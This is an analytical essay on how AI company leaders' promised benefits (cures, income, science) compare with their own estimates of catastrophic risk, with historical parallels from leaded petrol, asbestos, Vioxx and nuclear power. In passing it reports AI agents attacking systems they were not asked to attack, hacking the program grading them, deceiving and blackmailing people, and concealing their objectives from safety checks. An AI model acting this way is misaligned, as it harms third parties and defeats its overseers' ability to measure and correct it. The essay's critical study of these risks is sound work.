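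The two statements are hard to reconcile. If Isomorphic's first trial starts at the end of 2026, and trials and review take seven and a half years, as in the earlier example, the drug would reach patients in mid-2034, less than a year before the ten years run out. Hassabis could reply that later drugs will come faster and in large numbers, as they would need to because there are thousands of diseases.

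In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an AI that helps them reach their goals, make things, be better friends and become who they want to be. He contrasts this with plans to automate all valuable work and have people live on handouts from the proceeds. He doesn't name a disease, an income or a date by which anyone would be better off, so someone could use such an AI for years and still not know whether the promise had come true. OpenAI's "personal AGI" has the same problem.

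Zuckerberg's charity has been more definite. In 2016 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged $3 billion over ten years towards curing, preventing or managing all disease by the end of the century. That target date is about 65 years later than the one Hassabis gave in 2025.

Elon Musk, the head of xAI and Tesla, expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone will have a "universal high income", a phrase he used with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in 2023. In November 2025 he told an investment forum that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. In a podcast two months later he advised people not to worry about saving for retirement over that period, because it wouldn't matter. He has given a timeframe, but he hasn't said how high the income would be, who would pay it, or why the owners of the robots would share what they make. The retirement advice is also risky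 in a way that most benefit claims are not, because someone who stops saving at 50 and still needs the money at 65 will have lost 15 years of saving.

### The money behind the promises

Putting money towards a promise is some evidence that a company means it. The largest such commitment is $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", the foundation's term for preparing society for the harms of AI. The foundation added a nearer target in March 2026, when its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*).

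The Foundation is rich enough to do what it has promised. At the end of 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, which made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of the stake is shares and rights to shares, whose value depends on OpenAI's success. The Foundation would have to sell some of them to spend much of the money.

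The OpenAI Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025. Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, so very little can have gone to medical research. By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). So it reached its one-year target early, at least in approvals.

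Even if all the money approved this year counted towards the $25 billion, it would be 4% of that sum. At $1 billion every eight months, approving the rest would take another 16 years. Taylor's note sets no deadline for the full sum and doesn't divide it between curing diseases and resilience.

*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million from the OpenAI Foundation for scientific datasets. One project will test how well AI can predict how a drug spreads through the body, and another will try to publish the records of failed drugs, which companies usually keep private. The University of North Carolina received $40 million of the money, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). Its researchers will measure which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells and how strongly patients' immune systems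 react to them, so that doctors can design better cancer vaccines for individual patients.

Mahajan and Trefethen explain that AI can find new results in parts of mathematics without collecting data, but that many of the remaining breakthroughs in disease will need more data from the world. The critics of Amodei's essay argue something similar. OpenAI's own charity is spending money as if other things besides intelligence were in short supply.

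Investors have put far more into AI drug design than the Foundation has given away. Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The last two rounds were the largest investments in any biotechnology company in 2026, according to Jensen's *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026). These investments show that people with a lot to lose believe in the company, but they could still be wrong about the biology. Investors can also make money on a company whose drugs help only a few patients.

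### Grading the claims

The test of concreteness is whether a promise states a result, a quantity and a date. Many forecasts about AI also depend on something else happening first. Such a condition can make a claim fairer, but it can also make the claim impossible to prove wrong if the speaker alone decides when the condition has been met.

Hassabis made one very definite claim when he said in 2025 that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. He attached no condition, so the claim is wrong if fewer than two drugs had entered human trials by 31 December 2025. Drug companies normally announce their first trial, so an outsider can check whether it has begun without special knowledge.

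Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported that Altman said in December 2026 that OpenAI's next class of models will be able to "discover new science". This claim is so vague that it is hard to imagine what could prove it wrong. He named no field, so a new kind of battery or a new fact about beetles would count. He gave no amount, so one discovery would be enough. He also gave no date beyond the release of the next models, and OpenAI decides when that is.

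Most of the promises fall somewhere between these two:

| Claim | Result | Quantity | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: grants | Money committed | At least $1 billion | March 2027 | None |
| Hassabis: the end of disease | No more disease | All of it | About 2035 | None |
| Amodei: cancer | Fewer deaths and new cases | 95% or more | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists |
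| Brockman: medicine | Major advances | None | November 2027 to May 2028 | None |
| Musk: income | Optional work, high income | None | About 2035 to 2045 | None |
| Altman: research speed | Faster science | 100 to 1,000 years in one | None | Enough computing power |
| Altman: "too cheap to meter" | Very cheap AI | None | None | Machines build the data centres |
| Zuckerberg: personal superintelligence | A helpful AI | One for everyone | None | None |

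Only the first row has a result, a quantity and a fixed date that nobody could dispute, and it concerns investment rather than benefits. Among the medical promises, Hassabis's is the easiest to prove wrong because one surviving disease would disprove it, although he qualified it with "maybe".

Amodei's own claim now has a fixed deadline but a vaguer outcome. In a video for investors before Anthropic's share sale, he said that AI could stop four diseases from being major unsolved challenges in less than ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). That period ends in late 2036, whereas the one in his 2024 essay began only when powerful AI arrived. But "major unsolved challenge" is a much looser standard than a 95% fall in deaths. If cancer deaths fell by half, Amodei and a critic could still disagree about whether he had been right.

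### The predictions that have come due

Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". He was right, since AI has produced new mathematics this year. His 2021 forecast also came true, as people now routinely ask chatbots about contracts and symptoms. He said that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027, so that forecast isn't due yet.

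Amodei's best-known dated forecast is about programming. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had reached 90% at Anthropic and at some of its customers. It is fair to count the forecast as correct within Anthropic, but it was too early for the software industry as a whole, where in September 2025 most programmers still wrote much of their code themselves.

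Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" can't be proved wrong, because he also said it might take much longer. Anthropic was firmer in March 2025, when it told the White House it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. By June 2026, Amodei was making its arrival conditional on another year or two of steady improvement, which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The date has slipped, but by much less than many sceptics would have guessed in 2024.

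Hassabis missed his date for the first human trials. In a July 2025 interview with Fortune (2025), a company executive was still describing Isomorphic's plan to test its own drugs in people. In January 2026 Hassabis moved the first trials to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In its press release of 17 November, six weeks before the end of the year, Isomorphic reported good results from tests before human trials and said that these were "setting the stage for clinical entry". Other companies have already tested AI-designed drugs in people, so the delay is stronger evidence about Isomorphic than about the whole field. A year is not a long delay in drug development, but the forecast was about starting the first trial, the part of the process that a drug designer controls best.

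This list is too short to support much, but the forecasts about what AI can do have mostly come true, on time or somewhat late, while the one clear miss concerns getting a drug into people. Investors may be wrongly treating the two kinds of forecast as alike. The Wall Street Journal's *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* (2026) reports that technology's recent history is raising hopes that more powerful models will make intractable problems solvable. A good record of predicting models is a much weaker reason to trust these men about cancer than about the next model.

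### Is it honest to be vague?

Altman has a reasonable defence. In a podcast transcribed in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he said that the direction of progress is clear but the order of inventions is very hard to predict. His examples ranged from better video games to space elevators and tiny robots. Someone in 1900 might have guessed correctly that physics would transform medicine without having any idea of an MRI scanner. If a sceptic had insisted that they name a particular machine and a year, they would have made a false prediction instead of a true one.

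A detailed claim is also never more likely to be true than a looser claim that follows from it. "AI will cut cancer deaths by 95% by 2036" can't be more probable than "AI will reduce cancer deaths". So it would be perverse to think worse of Hassabis than of Zuckerberg because of a missed date, which was possible only because Hassabis was willing to give one.

But people who are unsure can say how unsure they are, as Amodei did when he told Patel there was a 90% chance that powerful AI would come within ten years. A single forecast of this kind can't be refuted, but a long series can show that someone is overconfident, for example if only half of the things they call 90% likely happen. "Maybe" and "well within grasp" can't be checked even in this way, because they don't state a probability.

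Vagueness is a serious problem when a promise has to justify a danger. Ten years without a single cure would not contradict "discover new science", and one new theorem would confirm it. The phrase could describe a slightly better painkiller or the end of cancer. Listeners naturally picture the end of cancer, but the speaker has promised only something like the painkiller. B could then be almost anything, so comparing it with p × H can't show that the risk is unjustified.

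Developers could easily make their promises more specific. Altman hopes for a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years. He could name the disease and say, for example, that he sees a 60% chance that a drug designed by an OpenAI model will slow Alzheimer's disease in a mid-sized trial by the end of 2030. He might well be wrong, but people would know what he was offering in exchange for the risk.

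## What chance of catastrophe do the same people admit, and how do they connect it to the promise?

Several of the people who promise these benefits have also publicly estimated the chance of disaster. At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. Elon Musk had by then given figures as high as 20%.

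A year later Evan Hubinger gave an estimate for extinction specifically, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported.

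Other leaders avoid giving numbers. Sam Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called himself optimistic but said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Demis Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no p(doom), because a number would imply more precision than anyone has, but he thought the risk was certainly above zero. Even so, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

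| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Musk, xAI | By September 2025 | Up to 20% | "Doom", undefined | None |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Pichai, Google | 2025 | "Pretty high" | "Doom", undefined | None |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Above zero | "Doom", undefined | None |
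| Altman, OpenAI | 2026 | None | "Unknown waters" | None |

### Why the numbers can't be compared

Amodei and Hubinger, his head of alignment research, were estimating different things, so the table doesn't show that Amodei is more worried. Someone who saw a 12% chance of extinction and a 13% chance of some other disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, could give both men's answers without contradiction.

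The estimates also differ in time frame. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% per decade, the cumulative risk would pass 25% after about 27 years. Amodei set no deadline, so his higher figure could imply a lower yearly risk. His two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves out AI that turns out to be moderately useful and moderately harmful, so he was probably speaking loosely.

When journalists repeat Amodei's estimate, they change the outcome again, making it more specific than what he said on stage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports it as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, while Axios gives the same range for "a catastrophic outcome".

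An estimate also depends on what the speaker assumes people will do. Amodei thinks building AI carefully can make the risk very small, so his figure must include a guess about how careful developers will be. A forecaster who expected a worldwide slowdown would give a lower number than one who expected a race, even if they agreed on every technical question.

Nobody derived these numbers from data. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts provides some evidence that he is right. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question named losing control of AI as the cause (Fortune, 2026). Extinction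 through loss of control is one kind of extinction through AI, so it can't be more likely. Respondents probably gave the higher figure because naming a cause made the danger easier to picture.

The estimates are therefore too rough to show whether the benefit, B, is greater than the expected harm, p × H. But they do show that the developers themselves think catastrophe is likely enough to matter. Anyone who defends Anthropic's work by its benefits has to show that B is greater than p × H with p at a tenth or more, or explain why the company's own leaders are wrong to put it that high.

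### From "our odds are good" to a call to slow down

In January 2026, four months after giving his 25% estimate, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his longest discussion of AI's dangers. He lists five: AI systems with hostile goals of their own, people using AI for destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption such as mass unemployment, and the indirect effects of changing the world so quickly.

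Amodei rejects two simple views about whether AI will develop hostile goals. The first is that AI is no more likely to turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner, because it does what its developers trained it to do. He answers that models have already deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated on tasks. The second is that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks this treats a neat theory as proof, since people who work with AI models every day find them much messier than in the theory.

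He himself thinks nobody can reliably predict what a model picks up in training. It might learn rebellion from science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves extinction for eating animals. He expects some of these odd traits to be persistent and destructive, and a capable enough system could act on one before anybody noticed, because a model can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. He calls this a real risk with "a measurable probability" but gives no figure.

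In January Amodei still thought limited rules were enough. He wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be necessary, but wanted better evidence of concrete danger first.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, Fortune reported. Altman said he also supported pacing AI development, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

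On 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down for the press but admit their fear in private. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

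Hubinger gave his estimate in a reply to Coxon, saying Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution". paddo argues that these replies did more than the resignation to spread the thread, because researchers had been quitting with similar warnings for two years without senior colleagues publicly confirming them.

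Coxon's critics pointed out that he had worked at Anthropic for at most a few months, and not on alignment. The Wall Street Journal had also published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had clearly planned the publicity. Planning publicity is a poor reason to disbelieve him, and it doesn't explain why people who kept their jobs agreed with him. Their agreement is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true, since people who work together and read the same arguments tend to reach the same conclusions.

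Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

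Amodei proposed slowing AI development while training continued, not pausing it for a year or two. He wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent the time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

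On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and had objected to a private company launching humanity into the final stage of AI development. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators and asked governments and competitors to help with the rest.

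### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The company warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act with great autonomy. Nolan notes that Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that such concerns exist even "within our organization".

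"To build AI is to harness cognition itself", Anthropic's founders write in their letter to investors, "and anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." They say they founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

Anthropic expects AI to greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infections. It also warns that people could use AI to design biological weapons and that authoritarian governments could use it to build surveillance states. It admits that spreading AI's benefits to society and guarding against its harms is "to some degree in tension" with the incentives of a for-profit company. Turner (2026) gives longer extracts in *Anthropic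 is not pitching Normal Technology*.

Amodei's 2024 essay described cancer deaths falling by 95% or more within a decade of powerful AI. The passage for investors makes the familiar promise, with a list of diseases and the word "potentially", but gives no quantity or date. The sentence about existential risk gives no probability either, so an investor who wanted to compare B with p × H would have to take the values for both from Amodei's essays and interviews.

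A warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence of sincere fear than it looks. Companies must by law list what could go wrong and can be sued for omissions, so their lawyers tend to include remote dangers as well as likely ones. Still, Anthropic wrote more than most, with risk factors filling 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, by Ortutay's count. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and a rival in AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%.

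Some of the details are more telling than the length because they would not have come from a lawyer's standard list. Anthropic's models now do a growing share of the company's research, including safety research. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says this may reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. The company also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

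In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company still played the danger down. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal business. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public. This gap comes partly from the law, which requires companies to disclose what might hurt shareholders, so the filing treats AI acting harmfully and at scale as a problem because it could "adversely affect our business".

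Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal form that might help it put safety before profit. Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders will control 50.1% of the ordinary votes. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't easily force the company to speed up or slow down.

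OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with this one. It has postponed its own share sale until 2027, according to *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026).

### Four ways to join the promise to the risk

The simplest way to connect the promised benefits to the risk is to say that they are worth it. Few leaders say so outright, and Amodei says this is the wrong way to frame it, because developers can change the size of the risk. Yet in the same November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "there are great benefits to AI". Someone who knows the danger and cites the benefits as a reason to go ahead rather than stop has judged them worth the remaining risk. Amodei would add that the remaining risk can be small, which makes his judgment more reasonable, but he is still weighing benefits against risk.

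In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview from before he called for a slowdown, Amodei imagined accepting economic growth of 9% a year instead of 10% to "buy insurance against all of these risks". He added, "I don't want to stop the reaction, I want to focus it." At 9%, an economy takes about 11 years to grow as much as it would in ten years at 10%. That delay of roughly one year per decade is close to the extra year or two he hoped for in 2026. By insurance he meant safety measures. His company has since told investors that real insurers may be unable to cover the loss.

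After releasing a new model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He was weighing the risk to everyone against his own curiosity, which can hardly count as a net-benefit defence.

A different argument is that the technology is coming anyway, so careful builders should lead. Coxon, describing this view from the inside, said people at Anthropic expect nobody else to behave responsibly and conclude that "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". In Amodei's words, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also claims that a careful leader makes its rivals more careful. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. The evidence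 for this is his own account. He admits, however, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The third link is that people will die if cures are delayed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable "just a few years after his death". Everyone now dying of a disease that AI might cure has the same interest in speed. But Amodei tells this story at the start of an essay in which he asks the industry to slow down, so he evidently thinks some delay is justified despite those deaths. If so, he can't use his father's death to rule out a longer delay without comparing what each extra year would save and lose.

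The benefits can also be a reason to reduce the risk. *The Adolescence of Technology* promises "a hugely better world on the other side" of the danger in order to make people work harder to reach it. Amodei's 2024 essay used the benefits in the same way, arguing that the market would mostly deliver them unless the risks prevented it.

### Is "justification" a fair word for this?

Only some of these arguments depend on the promised benefits. If AI would never cure anyone or make anyone richer, the claims that the benefits are worth the risk and that delay leads to deaths would fail. The claim that careful builders should lead would still hold as long as somebody dangerous wanted AI as a weapon. The case for reducing the risk would also hold, but it would rest only on avoiding disaster.

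In Amodei's 2024 essay, the benefits are mainly a reason for safety work, so "justification" is an unfair description of it. The word is also misleading for his argument about authoritarian states, which depends on who else would build AI and how much more dangerous their version would be. It is fair for what he wrote in September 2026, when he listed lost benefits among the drawbacks of not building AI, and in November, when he called stopping undesirable partly because those benefits would be lost.

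His defenders could reply that his argument doesn't need the word "undesirable", because if stopping is infeasible, it makes no difference whether it would be a good idea. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads the January essay in much this way, as affirming a commitment to race because others will go ahead regardless.

But whether a company's leader calls a pause infeasible or undesirable affects what the company does next. A chief executive who thought a pause was desirable but infeasible would try to make it feasible, for example by asking governments for a treaty and offering to stop if the others did. One who thinks it undesirable has no reason to try. Feasibility also depends partly on what these few men are willing to say. In January Amodei wanted limited rules, and by mid-September he, Altman and Musk were all publicly in favour of slowing down. They have agreed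 only in words so far, but few people would have predicted even that a year earlier. The promised benefits serve as an excuse here because they make a pause look like a loss that nobody should work to bring about.

In a related objection, Harlan Stewart, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, accuses the industry of reversing the burden of proof. He says developers should have to show that their project won't destroy the world, but they demand definitive proof that it will before they change course. Amodei did fault the pessimists in January for lacking "definitive proof". However, he was answering people who call disaster inevitable, a strong claim that needs strong support, and he changed course in September without such proof. Stewart's point still applies to the net-benefit defence, because the promise of cures makes stopping look like the choice that needs justification.

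Karpf judges Amodei by his conduct. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. The share sale alone doesn't prove this, because a company that wants to lead carefully also needs money for computers. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

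Anthropic's business plan is harder to reconcile with Amodei's warnings. In September he wrote that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that achieving it is the core of the company's plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In November Amodei proposed a law with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. These three positions are consistent only if Anthropic intends to keep racing towards the self-improvement Amodei fears until a government stops every developer at once. His reason for racing would then be the competition, but investors are paying for the revenue and the cures.

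## How did earlier makers of hazardous products argue from benefit?

Makers of hazardous products argued from benefit long before AI developers promised cures. Leaded petrol, asbestos, the painkiller Vioxx and nuclear power all had defenders who said that society would gain more from them than it lost. Each product did something useful, so none of these defences was a plain fraud.

### What the defenders promised

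In the 1920s a car engine wasted about 95% of the energy in its fuel. Compressing the fuel and air more before they burned could cut the waste, but it made the engine "knock", a rattle that worried drivers and could damage the motor. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that about three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock. Factory workers who handled the concentrated liquid hallucinated, became violent and in some cases died. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference on whether the fuel endangered the public, and the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the debate.

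Frank Howard, speaking for the company that sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". He said it could make a gallon of petrol go 50% further, and perhaps eventually 100%. Those gains depended on both new engines and new fuel, and the company's president, Charles Kettering, told the conference that his researchers had not yet changed the engine. The additive already reduced knocking for drivers. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau replied that it had been no gift of God to the workers, of whom she counted 11 dead and 149 poisoned.

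Asbestos, a mineral that hardly burns, became popular when cities were full of wood and open flames. Works in Progress' *The asbestos times* (2023) describes how, after a fire at a Chicago theatre in 1903, New York's inspectors set light to safety curtains to find out which were fake asbestos. The industry was still using fire safety to defend asbestos in 1976, when it spent £1 million on British advertisements. Dunn's *Playing with fire* (1976) describes one that showed heroic firefighters aided by asbestos. Asbestos did protect against fire. American fire deaths fell by more than 90% over the twentieth century, but nobody knows how much of that fall was due to asbestos, because fire codes, firefighting and insurers' requirements also improved.

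Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older ones. To test this, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis*, randomly assigned patients to Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, there were 21 ulcers, bleeds and similar events on Vioxx and 45 on naproxen. Merck's claim was the most concrete of the four, and random assignment showed that the choice of drug caused the difference.

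The same trial also measured serious clotting events, such as heart attacks. Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study* puts their rate at about 17 per 1,000 patients a year on Vioxx and 7 on naproxen. Most of the stomach events were less serious. The rate of severe ones, such as major bleeding, was 6 on Vioxx and 14 on naproxen. So for every 1,000 patients treated for a year, Vioxx prevented about 8 severe stomach events compared with naproxen and was linked to about 10 additional serious clots. "Half as many stomach problems" was true, but it was a poor guide to which drug was better for a patient.

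Lewis Strauss promoted an industry rather than a product. He chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency in charge of developing nuclear power, and in 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected an end to great famines, and much longer lives "as disease yields and man comes to understand what causes him to age". Sam Altman has since borrowed the phrase "too cheap to meter" for AI.

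Nuclear reactors went on to produce a great deal of electricity, but the children who Strauss said would enjoy power "too cheap to meter" still had metered electricity as adults. Some of Strauss's defenders say he meant fusion, which has never powered a home, rather than the fission reactors engineers were then building. He didn't specify, so even this prediction, famous as a failure, is hard to prove wrong.

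| Product | How concrete was the claim? | Did the product cause the gain? | What was the alternative? | Who checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 50% more distance per gallon, no date | Partly, since it also needed new engines | Petrol blended with alcohol or benzene | Mainly scientists paid by the lead industry, until the 1960s |
| Asbestos | Protection from fire, no quantity | Partly, since fire codes also improved | Fibreglass or mineral wool, for many uses | Government inspectors from 1898, and later independent doctors |
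| Vioxx | About half as many stomach events | Yes | Naproxen with a drug to protect the stomach | Researchers in trials that Merck paid for |
| Nuclear power | Electricity "too cheap to meter" within a generation | Yes for the electricity, but the price never fell that far | Mostly coal | Anyone with an electricity bill |

### Compared with what?

A month before the 1925 conference, Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors fuel laboratory, told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only known material that could stop engine knock. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, shows from company papers that Midgley knew this was false. He had privately called alcohol "the fuel of the future", and mixing 10% to 20% of it into petrol stopped knock as well as lead did. A few months after the conference, Howard wrote that blends with benzol (benzene) were as good as leaded petrol or better.

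Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, asked the chemists at the conference to find a substitute. She reminded them that Britain had replaced a poisonous warplane varnish in 1917, after 12 deaths, even though it was desperately short of planes. When she told Kettering in the hallway that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol, he offered to double her salary if she could name one.

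But Kettering's company could have made an honest case for lead. Americans were about to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol that year. A 10% blend would have needed 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol, whereas three cubic centimetres per gallon would have needed only about 9.5 million gallons of tetraethyl lead, at about a penny per gallon of petrol. Benzene was also a doubtful substitute, because it can cause leukaemia. The true benefit of lead was the money and trouble it saved compared with alcohol. That saving may have been large, but it was worth much less than stopping the knock, and it would have sounded less impressive.

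Sometimes asbestos had no reliable substitute, and sometimes a fire standard left builders without an approved one. Works in Progress reports that nothing else was reliable in brake linings until well into the 1940s. For insulation, Maines's *Engineering Standards as Collaborative Projects* describes a fire standard that hundreds of American building codes included between 1943 and 1991. It approved nine ways of insulating boilers and other heating equipment, and eight of them contained asbestos. The ninth wasn't allowed on hot pipes. A manufacturer could truthfully tell a builder that there was no approved alternative for a hot pipe, but the insurers, fire-safety organisations and government that had written the standard could have changed it.

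The defence also covered far too many products. At one point about 4,000 products contained asbestos, including toothpaste. Asbestos theatre curtains saved lives, which was a good reason to make them but no reason to put asbestos in toothpaste.

Worst Pills, Best Pills pointed out that the Vioxx trial left the drug's effect on the heart unclear because it had no placebo group. Either Vioxx was causing clots or naproxen was preventing them, and Merck favoured the second explanation. This hardly mattered to a patient choosing between the two drugs, because the risk of clots was higher on Vioxx either way. Patients needed a comparison between Vioxx and naproxen taken with a drug that protects the stomach, such as omeprazole, which was already on sale. That combination might have prevented many of the bleeds without the extra clots.

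Nuclear power is easier to defend when it is compared with the practical alternative, which for most of the industry's history was burning coal. Air pollution from coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, even counting the Chernobyl disaster. Critics of a product can choose the wrong baseline as easily as its makers, for example by weighing a reactor's accident risk against having no power station at all. Strauss was wrong about the price of nuclear power, but he would have been right if he had promised only that it would cause fewer deaths than coal.

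### Who checked, and how long it took

In the first official tests of leaded petrol, the US Bureau of Mines exposed animals to exhaust fumes under a contract that let General Motors control the results and the timing of their release. The 1925 conference resolved, at Burnham's request, that a new investigation should use only public money, and it endorsed the company's decision to stop selling the fuel in the meantime.

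The Surgeon General appointed seven experts, who reported in January 1926 in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926). They found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if it was properly regulated. They also said that they had studied few people for a short time, that longer use might reveal chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Sales resumed, but the investigation lapsed. For the next 40 years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, medical director of the company that sold the additive. He taught that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a threshold.

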